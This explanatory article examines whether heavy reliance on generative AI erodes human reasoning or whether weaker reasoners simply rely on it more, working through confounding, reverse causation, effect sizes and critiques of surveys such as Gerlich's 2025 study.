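# Does relying on AI weaken human reasoning, or do weaker reasoners rely on it more?

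## What is claimed, and how the same evidence could arise in two ways

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write text, code and arguments on request. People who rely on them heavily often score lower on reasoning tests than people who use them little, as Gerlich found in a 2025 survey of 666 people. Some commentators take this to mean that AI weakens thinking. *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload*, a psychology paper, traces this worry back to Socrates, who feared that writing would make people forgetful. But the survey would show the same pattern if AI did no harm and weaker reasoners simply used it more.

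Two hypothetical colleagues, Dana and Tom, take the same reasoning test without any tools. Dana, who has a chatbot write most of her reports, scores 60 out of 100. Tom, who uses one perhaps once a month, scores 70. Luck on the day could explain a gap like that between two people. If the gap appears across hundreds of people like Dana and Tom, luck becomes a poor explanation, and there are four other possible explanations.

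Relying on the chatbot may have lowered Dana's ability, because she stopped working through the evidence herself and is now out of practice. Or her low ability may have led her to rely on it, because she had always struggled with reports and the chatbot was a relief. Researchers call the second possibility reverse causation, and it fits what psychologists know about everyday behaviour. *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload* reviews studies showing that adults hand over more of a task when they do it poorly unaided, and that they often act on their beliefs about their own competence even when those beliefs are wrong.

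A third factor, called a confounder, could also cause both the reliance and the score. Suppose Dana has twice Tom's caseload. The extra work leads her to use the chatbot more and leaves her tired on the day of the test, so she would score 60 even if the chatbot had not affected her reasoning. Finally, reliance and low ability may reinforce each other. Dana might start slightly behind, rely on the chatbot, practise less, fall further behind and then rely on it more.

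Selection refers to differences between users and non-users that existed before the use and affect the outcome. Dana's early struggle with reports is an example, and so is her caseload if it came before the chatbot. Selection and a real effect of reliance can occur together. Eight points of the ten-point gap between Dana and Tom might come from earlier differences and two from the chatbot, but a survey taken on a single day would show only the total.

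### What people hand over to a tool

Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people use something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task requires. Later researchers quote the definition from Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), which is broad enough to include both setting a phone reminder and tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture.

Tools take over different parts of a task. GPS takes over finding the way, and *Offloading under cognitive load* uses the example of Google Maps, which frees the attention that a driver would otherwise spend on road signs. In *Not all cognitive offloading is equal*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish calculators, which take over computation, and search engines, which take over memory, from generative AI, which can take over reasoning, synthesis and evaluation. For example, a manager who asks a chatbot to compare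 two suppliers and write the recommendation has offloaded the comparison itself. Evidence about calculators and GPS is therefore useful for the AI question but indirect, since it concerns narrower skills.

Reliance, meaning how much of a task a person lets a tool do, also differs from how often the person opens the tool. Dana might consult the chatbot ten times on a report and rewrite everything it produces, while a colleague might consult it once and send off the result. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Borrowed or kept?* that counting use will probably not settle whether AI dulls the abilities it assists, because the same amount of use can leave the user with very different amounts of work.

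### Four meanings of "AI erodes reasoning"

People who say that AI erodes reasoning may have any of four things in mind, and each needs its own measurement.

The mildest claim is that people put in less effort while they are using AI. To test this, researchers compare people doing the same task with and without AI, and measure effort during the task through time spent, amount of rewriting or brain activity. A positive result is almost certain, because offloading means doing less of the mental work yourself. Researchers can't tell from that result whether the person's ability has changed.

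A different claim is that people learn less from a session in which AI helps them. Testing this requires a comparison group that does the session without AI. Everyone then takes a test, also without AI, on what the session should have taught. The quality of the work done during the session can't replace that test. The first principle of the review *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) is that performance with assistance is not the same as competence that the person retains. If session after session teaches too little, the person never acquires the ability, because the tool did the practice. This is missed learning, which some researchers call never-skilling.

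Someone may also mean that people perform worse just after they lose AI. Researchers can test this in an afternoon by giving one group AI for a set of problems, taking it away, and comparing that group's next few answers with those of people who never had it. A drop would show worse unaided performance, but several things besides damaged ability can cause it. Riva and colleagues point to motivation and the sudden change in conditions. Liu, Guo and colleagues add that careless work habits may carry over from the assisted task, and that the group without AI has already warmed up by working unaided.

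The most serious claim is skill loss, a lasting decline in an ability the person already had. It also needs the most evidence. Researchers have to show that the person had the skill, follow them through weeks or months of relying on AI, and then test them unaided after any temporary dip in motivation would have passed. They also need a comparison group over the same months, because scores change as people age and improve as they repeat a test. Retesting after renewed practice would show whether the skill was lost or only rusty.

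There is little evidence on whether generative AI causes skill loss. Riva and colleagues found that most studies cover only minutes to weeks. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that early AI studies do not establish a decline that persists after people lose the assistance. But nobody has followed enough people for long enough to rule out skill loss either.

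Press coverage in 2026 often failed to separate the four claims. A July story from Agence France-Presse (AFP), published by Dunya News as *Generative AI's power sparks fears of dumbing humans down* (2026), described experiments with 1,222 participants in which AI help raised scores in the short term but lowered them "in the long run". *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reported those experiments, found that scores dropped just after the AI was taken away, following a session of 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers worried that long-run harm might follow.

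The same AFP story reported that a 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found "less critical thinking capability" in students who wrote essays with AI. According to Jolakoski and colleagues, the study found poorer recall of quotations straight after writing and weaker connectivity between brain regions during the task. Those are measures of memory for one essay and of engagement while writing it. The story mentioned near its end that large long-term studies are lacking. But the South China Morning Post ran the same text under the headline *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (2026), and a reader who saw only that headline would have come away with the idea of a general and lasting decline.

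More careful reporting can blur the claims too. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, puts two different findings under one headline. After experienced endoscopists began working with AI, they found fewer precancerous growths when working without it, and software engineers learned less from a coding task when they had an AI assistant. The endoscopists may have lost part of a skill they once had, while the engineers missed some learning of a new one. The remedy would be regular unaided practice for the endoscopists and better teaching for the engineers. Rosen (2026), in *Is AI making us dumber?*, shifts from intelligence to endangered skills to weaker learning between the headline and the summary line. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, separates people's results with AI from what they can do after it is removed, and asks for evidence of what they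 can do without it before anyone speaks of lasting harm.

### The comparison a causal claim needs

The claim that reliance lowered Dana's score means that she would have scored higher if she had not relied on the chatbot. The ideal evidence would be two scores for Dana on the same day, one after two years with the chatbot and one after the same two years without it, but only one of those scores can exist. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference and concludes that researchers cannot observe the effect on any one person but can estimate an average effect by comparing groups that differ only in the exposure under study.

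Tom is a poor substitute for the missing Dana. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* illustrates the same mistake with a comparison of gum health between people who own bookshelves and people who don't. The two groups may have different gum health, but they also differ in income, social position and many other ways that nobody has measured, so the comparison can't show that owning bookshelves made the difference.

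A hypothetical office illustrates how large the distortion can be. It has 100 people with heavy caseloads, who average 60 on a reasoning test, and 100 with light caseloads, who average 70. AI has no effect on anyone's reasoning. Eighty of the busier people rely heavily on AI, but only 20 of the others do. The 100 heavy users then average 62 (80 people at 60 and 20 at 70), and the 100 light users average 68. A survey would find a six-point gap even though the true effect is zero. If heavy reliance did lower each user's score by two points, the gap would be eight points, and caseloads would still account for six of them.

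A researcher who had recorded caseloads could compare people with similar caseloads and recover the true two points. This adjustment works only for confounders that the researcher identified and measured well, and a real office would have many others. Matching people on caseload also wouldn't correct for reverse causation, where people rely on AI because they find reasoning hard.

Random assignment deals with all of these problems. In a randomised trial, the researcher tosses a coin for each of the 200 people to decide who gets the AI. The two groups then have roughly the same mix of busy and unhurried people, of strong and weak reasoners, and of traits that nobody recorded. Both groups would average about 65 if the AI had no effect. If it lowered scores by two points, the AI group would average about 63, and the gap would be close to the true effect. *Evaluation of randomized controlled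 trials* explains that patients outside a trial pick a treatment for many tangled reasons, such as how ill they are or how much they hope for, and that randomisation replaces all those reasons with chance.

A trial of this kind can show whether AI lowered performance in the conditions the researchers set up, but not why heavy and light users differ in a survey. Even if a trial found that AI lowered scores by two points, most of the difference between heavy and light users outside the laboratory could still come from selection.

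### Reading the numbers

Surveys usually report a correlation, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0, a straight line can't help predict people's scores from how much they rely on AI. At −1, it predicts their scores perfectly, and more reliance always goes with a lower score. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of −0.3 corresponds to only 9%. Zhu and colleagues asked 589 students and early-career workers how far they let AI replace their thinking and how far they used it to prompt their own. The two habits correlated at 0.08, so people who do a lot of one are hardly more likely to do the other. A correlation is the same whichever measure comes first, so it can't show whether relying on AI weakens reasoning or weaker reasoners rely on AI more.

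Trials more often report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the experiment by Liu, Guo and colleagues, people told to adopt AI output scored 0.38 points lower on a later unaided essay, on a seven-point scale, than people who had never had AI, a *d* of −0.28. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group would score at about the 39th percentile of the group without AI, and a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random person from the AI group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. An effect of this size is hard to spot in any individual, but it could matter across a whole school or profession.

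Any such estimate comes from a limited number of people, and different participants would have given a somewhat different figure. The 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. One of the experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues gave a *d* of −0.20 with an interval from −0.36 to −0.03. This puts the average AI user at about the 42nd percentile, but the data are compatible with anything from the 36th to the 49th, or from a modest harm to one that hardly anyone would notice. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but they do not show that there is none.

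The interval covers only the uncertainty from chance. In the invented office, a survey of a million people with the same mix of caseloads would show a gap of eight points between heavy and light users, with almost no margin of error, but the true effect of reliance would still be two points.

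## Who chooses to rely on a tool

Caseloads determined who relied on AI in the invented office, but real people choose for themselves, one task at a time. Their reasons determine how people who rely on a tool differ from those who don't. For instance, someone may rely on GPS because of a poor sense of direction, but someone who uses a chatbot out of curiosity about new software may reason as well as anyone.

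Psychologists have studied this choice most closely with a simpler tool, the reminder. In *Optimal Use of Reminders*, Gilbert, Bird and colleagues (2020) had people drag numbered circles off a screen in order while remembering that certain circles had to go to a particular edge. Participants could use their own memory and earn the full reward for each circle they remembered, or set reminders and earn less per circle. Some trials allowed only memory and others only reminders, so the researchers could measure how well each person did with each and work out which option would earn that person more.

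Suppose someone remembers 55% of the circles unaided and all of them with reminders. If each circle is worth ten points without reminders, this person earns 5.5 points per circle on average, so they should refuse reminders if using them lowers the value to five points and accept them if it lowers the value to six. Someone who remembers 80% should refuse them even at seven. Sensible choices alone would therefore produce selection, because people with weaker memories gain more from reminders. Participants with poorer memories did set more reminders, but on average participants also set more than would have maximized their points. The size of this bias was stable from one occasion to another, and it was larger in people who underrated their memory.

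### Ability and confidence

How well people do unaided and how well they expect to do both affect whether they rely on a tool. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews an earlier experiment that separated the two. Participants first did the task from memory and predicted their own performance, and then they could set reminders. Those who had remembered less set more reminders, and so did those who had predicted they would remember less, regardless of their actual accuracy. In one version, predictions and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (−0.01), yet participants who predicted worse performance still set more reminders.

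Low confidence could predict reliance without causing it, so in 2020 Gilbert and colleagues tried to change people's confidence. They described the same level of performance to some participants as excellent and to others as leaving room for improvement, and they varied the difficulty of the practice trials. Praise and easy practice raised confidence without improving memory, and the participants who became more confident relied less on reminders. This result doesn't always replicate. In *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, training made people's confidence more accurate but didn't change their excess use of reminders. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, call the results of such interventions mixed. Confidence is probably one of several causes of reliance.

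The link between low confidence and tool use doesn't depend much on whether anyone suggests the tool. *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading* compared people who were told how to set reminders with people who had to think of the strategy themselves. The second group set reminders for fewer of their intentions, but in both groups less confident people set more reminders.

Ability can be a poor guide to how much people rely on a tool. In a study that Gilbert and colleagues review, people aged 65 to 84 remembered less than people aged 18 to 30, but they also overestimated how well they would do. They set only slightly more reminders than the younger group, a difference that could be due to chance, and still did worse. Judging memory by the number of reminders would have missed most of the gap between the two groups.

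### Effort, stakes, habit and trust

Some participants in the 2020 experiments became overconfident after praise and easy practice. Overconfidence alone should have led them to use too few reminders, but they still used too many. When a later experiment paid people for their performance, the excess shrank but did not vanish, which suggests that people had been using reminders partly to avoid the effort of remembering. But Chiu and Gilbert (2023), in *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading*, found that people set fewer reminders when setting them took more physical work.

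Stakes affect whether people rely on a tool, because a tool often gives a nearly certain result while relying on memory is a gamble. *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* compares this choice to a well-known preference about money. Most people would take $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. When the same sums are losses, most people prefer to gamble. A cautious person might therefore rely on a tool more than an equally able person who doesn't mind risk.

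People also tend to carry on with whatever they did last. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, randomly assigned participants to do two small tasks either with a chatbot or alone, then let them choose whether to use it for two easy ones. Those who had started with the chatbot chose it 44.5% of the time, against 27.7% for those who had started alone. Because the starting condition was random, the difference can't reflect ability. Studies of search engines have found a similar carry-over. Need can't explain all reliance either. In another experiment in the paper, where people chose freely from the start, more than a fifth of participants used the chatbot for tasks such as adding 27 and 56. In a third, people expected AI to save about 56 seconds a task, but it saved about 8.

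The evidence on trust is less consistent. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people delegated more decisions to the AI when they believed it would get them right, and also when they trusted automation in general. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), Maier, Schwabe and colleagues found no clear link between general trust in AI and how often people asked it for complete answers. A likely explanation is that the task was fraction arithmetic, which hardly anyone doubted a chatbot could do.

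### Who asks AI for help

The experiment by Maier and colleagues also provides some of the best evidence on confidence and AI use. Before the first problem, participants rated their confidence in doing the task without AI from one to five, on a question adapted from a survey of knowledge workers. The 558 people who had an assistant could then ask it for a hint, an intermediate result or the whole answer. Each extra point of confidence went with 68% lower odds of asking for the whole answer on a given problem. If people at one confidence level had a 50% chance of asking, those one point higher would have about a 24% chance. The more confident participants also did better on a later test without AI, so their confidence probably reflected some real ability.

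Confidence in a particular answer has a similar effect. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered reasoning puzzles, rated their confidence and then saw the AI's answer. They adopted that answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident.

There is less evidence on whether reliance on AI tracks measured ability, and it is mixed. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) compared people with more and less education on a work task. Both groups sent about three messages and asked for help with about 61% of the task's components, but the less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the AI's text into their answer in full, a difference that counting messages would have missed. Liu, Christian and colleagues, by contrast,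 found no clear difference in earlier unaided scores between people who went on to ask the AI for answers, those who asked for explanations and those who ignored it.

Stronger reasoners may even be the ones who use AI more. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that more frequent users of AI described themselves as more careful about checking it. People can overrate themselves, but those who rated themselves as more careful were also better at judging whether a chatbot's statements were true. Keen and well-informed people may take up new tools sooner.

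Price may also affect how much people rely on a tool. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested 124 people on logic puzzles without help, then offered most of them hints at a randomly assigned price. People charged 0.1 points per hint asked for 6.7 hints on average, and those charged 0.18 points asked for 3.3, but with only about 40 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. Of the 82 people who could buy hints, 33 bought none. Groups made similar by random assignment can evidently use AI to different degrees, and people offered hints at the same price can differ even more.

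For reminders, reliance is independently linked to both ability and confidence. For AI, the link with confidence is well supported, while the link with ability is plausible but uneven. Researchers who control for only one of these do not remove selection on the other. Maier and colleagues found that for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of problems on which people took the whole answer, their odds of getting a later test question right were 32% lower. They adjusted for confidence but did not test fraction skills beforehand, so some of those who took the most answers may have been worse at fractions than others who felt equally confident.

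### How selection alone can produce a gap

A small model shows how large a correlation selection can create. Suppose that reliance has no effect on ability. Weaker reasoners rely more, so reliance and ability correlate at −0.4. The reasoning test is very good and correlates at 0.9 with ability. Suppose also that all the relationships follow straight lines and that only ability connects reliance with the test score. The correlation between reliance and the score is then the product of the two:

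−0.4 × 0.9 = −0.36

In a survey of this population, heavy users would do noticeably worse, but the tool would cause none of the difference. The −0.4 is an assumption for illustration, and the real figure could be smaller, larger or, if keen learners adopt AI first, positive.

The usual remedy is to control for something related to ability, such as education. Let education correlate at 0.5 with ability and be connected with reliance and the test only through ability. It then correlates at −0.20 with reliance (−0.4 × 0.5) and at 0.45 with the score (0.9 × 0.5). Controlling for education means subtracting from reliance and from the score whatever education predicts, and correlating what remains. The result is the partial correlation:

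(−0.36 − (−0.20 × 0.45)) / √((1 − 0.20²) × (1 − 0.45²)) = −0.27 / 0.875 ≈ −0.31

Comparing people with the same education leaves most of the false effect in place. A correlation of 0.5 between education and ability means that education accounts for only a quarter of the variation in ability. People with the same degree therefore still vary widely in ability, and the weaker reasoners among them still rely more on the tool and score lower.

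A better control for prior ability would reduce the bias but not remove it. If the researchers had given an earlier test that was as good as the final one, correlating 0.9 with ability, controlling for it would still leave an association of about −0.13. In a survey of 666 people, the size of Gerlich's, the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.20 to −0.05. Because that interval excludes zero, the researchers would probably report that reliance predicts worse reasoning "over and above" prior ability. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) showed that this mistake is common when researchers measure a confounder imperfectly. It becomes more likely as samples grow, because even a small leftover bias can be statistically significant in a large sample.

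The result also depends on the assumption about education. Educated people may use AI more because they have desk jobs, and this could cancel out their smaller need for it. If it did, education would be unrelated to reliance, and controlling for education would change the correlation from −0.36 to −0.40, further from the true value.

Suppose the same model also includes confidence, which is unrelated to ability, correlates at −0.3 with reliance, and correlates at 0.2 with the test score because confident people persist longer with hard questions. Selection now produces a correlation of −0.42 between reliance and the test score. Controlling perfectly for ability alone leaves −0.15, controlling perfectly for confidence alone leaves −0.39, and only controlling for both brings the correlation to zero.

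### When low skill and reliance feed each other

In those calculations ability stays fixed, so they leave out the spiral in which Dana might fall further and further behind.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this loop with two equations. One variable is a person's unaided skill, from 0 to 1, and the other is the share of tasks the person hands to AI. Skill grows when the person practices and decays when they hand tasks over. The share rises when the AI does better work than the person and falls when the person does better.

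The outcome depends on where someone starts. In one example, an AI has a skill of 0.5 and two people each have a skill of 0.4, but one hands over 20% of tasks to the AI and the other 30%. If those shares stayed fixed, the two people would reach skills of about 0.67 and 0.54 under the paper's default settings. If the shares instead respond to performance, the first person practises enough to overtake the AI, gradually stops using it and approaches a skill of 1. The second never catches up with the AI and hands over more tasks, and their skill falls towards 0. A more capable AI is harder to overtake, so more starting points lead to a skill near 0.

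A survey of these two people years later would show low skill alongside heavy reliance, and neither selection nor harm alone would explain it. Controlling for their current skill would hide part of the harm, because reliance has already affected that skill. Researchers would need to measure skill and reliance before the two people diverged and keep measuring both over time.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) extends the loop to a whole population. In its model, people who work without AI gain skill, people who use it lose skill, and both tend to copy whoever is doing better. AI work also loses value as it spreads, because everyone's output starts to look alike. If the loss of skill outweighs this drop in value, the population can settle at either low AI use and high skill or high AI use and low skill. In the paper's main example,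 most people work without AI until its benefit reaches about 0.93 of what a fully skilled person gains by working without it. Use then jumps and doesn't fall back until the benefit drops to about 0.33. If people rarely switch, the population can also split into skilled people who work without AI and dependent people who can't.

Jolakoski and colleagues built a broader model with three variables: fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems), crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge) and the capability of machines. Reliance is not a variable. In the model, each human ability supports the other. AI can strengthen or weaken that support, and its influence grows as machines become more capable relative to people.

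The main result is that AI can lower both reasoning and knowledge, raise both, or raise one and lower the other, depending on the balance of its effects. In one set of examples, AI directly weakens fluid reasoning by a fixed amount but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. With little of that help, reasoning falls by 5.8 points and knowledge by 4.1 on an IQ-like scale. With a moderate amount, reasoning falls by 2.1 and knowledge rises by 3.4. With a lot, reasoning rises by 2.3 and knowledge by 12.2. In a different case, AI makes reasoning contribute less to knowledge. If this effect is strong enough and machines keep improving, people's knowledge no longer has a positive level at which it can settle.

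All three papers use models rather than measurements. Huang and Vishnoi assume that reliance erodes skill, which is the point in dispute, and work out what would follow. Frigerio and colleagues do the same. Jolakoski and colleagues allow for harm or benefit, but they chose the strengths of AI's effects to explore the possibilities. They know of no multi-year record of people's abilities under sustained AI use from which to estimate the actual strengths.

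## Surveys linking AI use to weaker critical thinking

The most widely discussed figures on the gap between heavy and light AI users come from *AI Tools in Society*, in which Gerlich (2025) concluded that frequent users think less critically, largely because they offload mental work.

Gerlich advertised a 23-question survey on social media in the UK and kept 666 responses. Of the participants, 48% had doctorates and half were middle or top managers. Because people chose whether to respond, the survey may have mainly attracted those who were keen on AI or proud of their critical thinking. People who were neither would then be missing, which could make the two traits look negatively correlated in the sample even if they are unrelated in the population.

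Every measure was self-reported, mostly on a six-point scale. Participants reported how often they used AI tools such as virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms, how far they relied on them for decisions and how much they trusted them. The offloading questions covered search engines, phone reminders and looking up answers instead of working them out. The eight critical thinking questions covered topics such as how often people evaluate their sources and how confident they are at spotting fake news.

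Gerlich's article says that it drew on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a test with 25 multiple-choice and 25 open questions. But the printed questionnaire contains no question with a right answer, and its scores show how people describe their own habits. The Decoder's *Frequent AI use linked to lower critical thinking scores, research shows* nevertheless reported that frequent users did worse on critical thinking tests.

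The article prints two sets of correlations and doesn't explain why they differ:

| Pair of measures | Correlation matrix | Summary of correlations |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and offloading | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| Offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |

The −0.49 may be the correlation for a single question, because the text gives −0.494 as the correlation between AI use and how often people evaluate sources. It matters which of the two figures is right, because squaring them gives 24% and 46% of the variation.

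Participants aged 17 to 25 reported more AI use, more offloading and less critical thinking than those aged 46 and over. More educated participants reported less AI use (a correlation of −0.34) and more critical thinking (0.34).

### The correction and the criticism

In September 2025 Gerlich's *Correction* replaced a table that had duplicated the one giving results for critical-thinking scores, and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. The replacement covers a different question, about how often people do demanding things such as reading books or debating. Yet its figures for education and gender match those for critical thinking to the second decimal place, which would almost never happen with two different questions. The figures fit the printed answers to the question about demanding activities, so the critical-thinking table is probably the wrong one. That table is also the article's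 evidence that critical thinking differs with AI use, but it has no row for AI use.

Other critics focus on the study's design. *Highly-Cited “AI Erodes Critical Thinking” Study Appears To Be AI Generated Slop*, a post from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, summarises a February 2026 critique by N. Pookins. Pookins objects that the sample is unrepresentative, that the survey measures people's beliefs about themselves, and that questions meant to measure different things are nearly the same.

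The questionnaire supports all three objections. One question about AI use asks how often people use AI tools to find information, and one about offloading asks how often they use search engines to find it. This overlap may be why the two measures correlate so strongly. Half of the critical-thinking questions also mention AI, such as one asking whether people question the assumptions behind AI tools' answers. Pookins also suspects that AI wrote the article, but that would not by itself make the data wrong.

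### Why the mediation analysis can't show direction

Gerlich proposes that AI use increases offloading, which then weakens critical thinking. To test this, Gerlich used mediation analysis, which splits an association into a part that runs through a middle variable and a part that doesn't. Each extra point of AI use was associated with a critical thinking score 0.42 points lower. Offloading accounted for 0.25 of those points, or 60%, and the other 0.17 did not run through offloading.

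The summary correlations show how the method splits the total association between AI use and critical thinking, −0.68, into two parts. AI use predicts offloading with a coefficient of 0.72. Among people with the same AI use, offloading predicts critical thinking with a coefficient of −0.54. Multiplying the two gives about −0.39, the part that runs through offloading. The remaining −0.29 is the direct part.

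The model can also be reversed, so that people who think less critically offload more, and people who offload more turn to AI. Critical thinking then predicts offloading at −0.75, and offloading predicts AI use at 0.48 among people with the same level of critical thinking. The part through offloading is now −0.36 and the direct part is −0.32, so the total is again −0.68. Both versions reproduce all three correlations exactly, and a researcher who had started from the second would have reported that offloading partly explains why weak critical thinkers use AI.

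The share of the association that offloading accounts for can't show whether AI use or critical thinking comes first either. With the other set of correlations, that share is 38% if AI use comes first and 83% if critical thinking does. The percentages differ because AI use and offloading are so strongly correlated in that set, not because the second order is more likely.

A model in which none of the three measures affects the others, and a single hidden factor explains all three correlations, fits just as well. That factor could be how people feel about technology, for instance. If it correlates at 0.81 with AI use, 0.89 with offloading and −0.84 with critical thinking, multiplying these figures in pairs gives correlations of 0.72 between AI use and offloading, −0.68 between AI use and critical thinking, and −0.75 between offloading and critical thinking.

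A statistically significant result shows only that the mediated effect is unlikely to be zero. Participants answered all 23 questions in one sitting, so the data can't show whether AI use or weaker critical thinking came first. Riva and colleagues also point out that the design does not establish causality. Gerlich recommends experiments and long-term studies, but also writes that AI use "negatively impacts" critical thinking, which goes beyond what the data can show.

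Gerlich's 50 interviews contain hints of causation in both directions. Some participants felt that they were losing their ability to think critically, which fits a harmful effect of AI, although people can be wrong about why they have changed. One older participant avoided relying on AI for fear of losing the ability to analyse things independently, so an existing attitude to thinking determined how much that person used it.

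### Could ability alone explain the gap?

The selection explanation should be tested equally hard. As in the earlier model, a single common cause produces a correlation equal to the product of its correlations with the two measures. If ability again correlated at 0.9 with the test, its correlation with AI use would have to be −0.54 to produce Gerlich's smaller correlation and −0.76 to produce the larger one. Both would be surprisingly strong, given the uneven evidence that weaker reasoners rely more on AI.

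The survey also had no such test. Because no correlation can be stronger than 1, ability would have to correlate with people's self-ratings at 0.49 or more to produce the smaller figure, and at 0.68 or more to produce the larger one. Even if that correlation were 0.5, a generous assumption, ability would have to correlate with AI use at −0.98 to produce the smaller figure and at −1.36, which is impossible, to produce the larger. Ability alone is therefore not a plausible explanation.

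The same arithmetic applies to the claim that AI damages ability. If AI use lowers ability, and lower ability leads people to rate themselves lower, the association is the product of those two links, so a weak link between ability and self-ratings makes −0.68 impossible. AI could still change what people do without changing what they can do. Someone who gets answers from a chatbot may stop comparing sources, and would say so in a survey, but could still compare them well if they had to.

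Several common causes together could produce the gap, because the products add up if the causes are unrelated to one another. In the following example, Gerlich's survey supplies the figures for education, and the rest are assumptions:

| Common cause | Link to AI use | Link to self-rated critical thinking | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | −0.34 | 0.34 | −0.12 |
| Age | −0.40 | 0.30 | −0.12 |
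| Ability | −0.30 | 0.30 | −0.09 |
| Self-image | −0.40 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| Total | | | −0.49 |

These four causes would produce all of the smaller correlation even if AI had no effect. To reach −0.68, self-image would need links of about 0.6 in size, which seems high. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. If the links for age, ability and self-image were half as strong, the four causes would produce only −0.21, leaving −0.28 to be explained by AI use or something else.

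The table includes self-image because people reported both their own AI use and their own critical thinking. People who pride themselves on thinking independently may report little dependence on technology and a lot of checking, whatever they actually do. Other habits of answering surveys would make the correlation less negative. For example, people who tend to choose high numbers for every question would report both more AI use and more critical thinking.

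Age could also explain the link, since younger people reported more AI use and less critical thinking. Gerlich reports that AI use still predicted lower scores after controlling for demographic variables, but the printed list of predictors includes education and not age. In the same analysis, people who relied more on AI for decisions had higher critical-thinking scores once the other answers were held constant. Neither result is strong evidence, because the predictors overlap so much.

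### Confidence and reported effort at work

Surveys can ask about particular tasks instead of general habits. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, recruited 319 people online who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three tasks they had done with it, yielding 936 usable examples. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically, and whether six kinds of mental work, from recalling facts to evaluating quality, had taken more or less effort than they would have without AI.

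Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. The share of answers reporting less effort ranged from 55% for evaluation to 79% for understanding and organising information.

Confidence in AI was associated with less reported critical thinking, and confidence in oneself with more. Each extra point of confidence that AI could do the task, on a five-point scale, went with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. If 60% of people at one confidence level reported it, about 43% of those one level higher would. Each extra point of confidence in doing the task without AI went with about 30% higher odds, which would raise 60% to about 66%. Confidence in evaluating the AI's output had a similar positive association.

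Trusting AI may lead people to stop thinking, but the task itself could also affect both how much they trust AI and how much they think. A worker who asks a chatbot to tidy up a routine email will probably be confident that it can, and will also see little to think critically about. One participant said critical thinking "didn't feel relevant" for such a task, and 55 of the 319 participants said they had skipped it because a task was trivial. Microsoft Research, where most of the team worked, later noted in a blog post that people may review AI output less critically when they see a task as low-stakes. Lee and colleagues recorded the broad type of each task, such as creating something or finding information, but not its difficulty or importance.

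Participants who tended to reflect on their work were also more likely to report thinking critically when using AI. That habit may well have come before their use of AI, which would make this a case of selection.

The survey can't show whether anyone's ability changed, because people can report less effort for different reasons. An experienced lawyer who spots a false citation in a chatbot's draft within seconds would report less effort than a trainee who takes an hour to find it, but the lawyer has more ability. Someone who never checked the draft might also report little effort. Lee and colleagues found that participants sometimes confused putting less effort into using AI with putting less effort into thinking critically, especially when they were happy with the result. Every participant used AI regularly, so they relied on memory or guesses to compare it with working unaided.

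According to the paper, its analysis does not establish causation. Fortune (2025) reported that relying too much on tools such as ChatGPT was associated with "weaker critical thinking", which readers could easily take to mean weaker ability. The data support a milder claim, that people feel they put in less effort while using AI.

### Students who use AI routinely

For *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (January 2026), Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities about their lasting habits. The students rated their trust in generative AI, how routinely they used it, and three habits in their coursework: reflecting on their own understanding, wanting to know why things work, and thinking critically.

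The researchers fitted a model in which trust in AI leads to routine use, and routine use weakens thinking habits. An increase of one standard deviation in trust went with an increase of 0.64 standard deviations in use. An increase of one standard deviation in use went with decreases of 0.66 standard deviations in reflection, 0.41 in critical thinking and 0.21 in desire to understand. Multiplying the coefficients for the two steps gives the estimated effect of trust through use, which for critical thinking is 0.64 × −0.41 = −0.26.

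The researchers chose the direction of the arrows from theory. For each habit taken alone, a chain from the habit to use to trust would fit the same correlations. This reversed chain is also plausible, since a student who doesn't care why a proof works has less reason to write it without help. The researchers acknowledge that the data show associations and that unmeasured confounders may remain, but they often describe use as affecting the habits.

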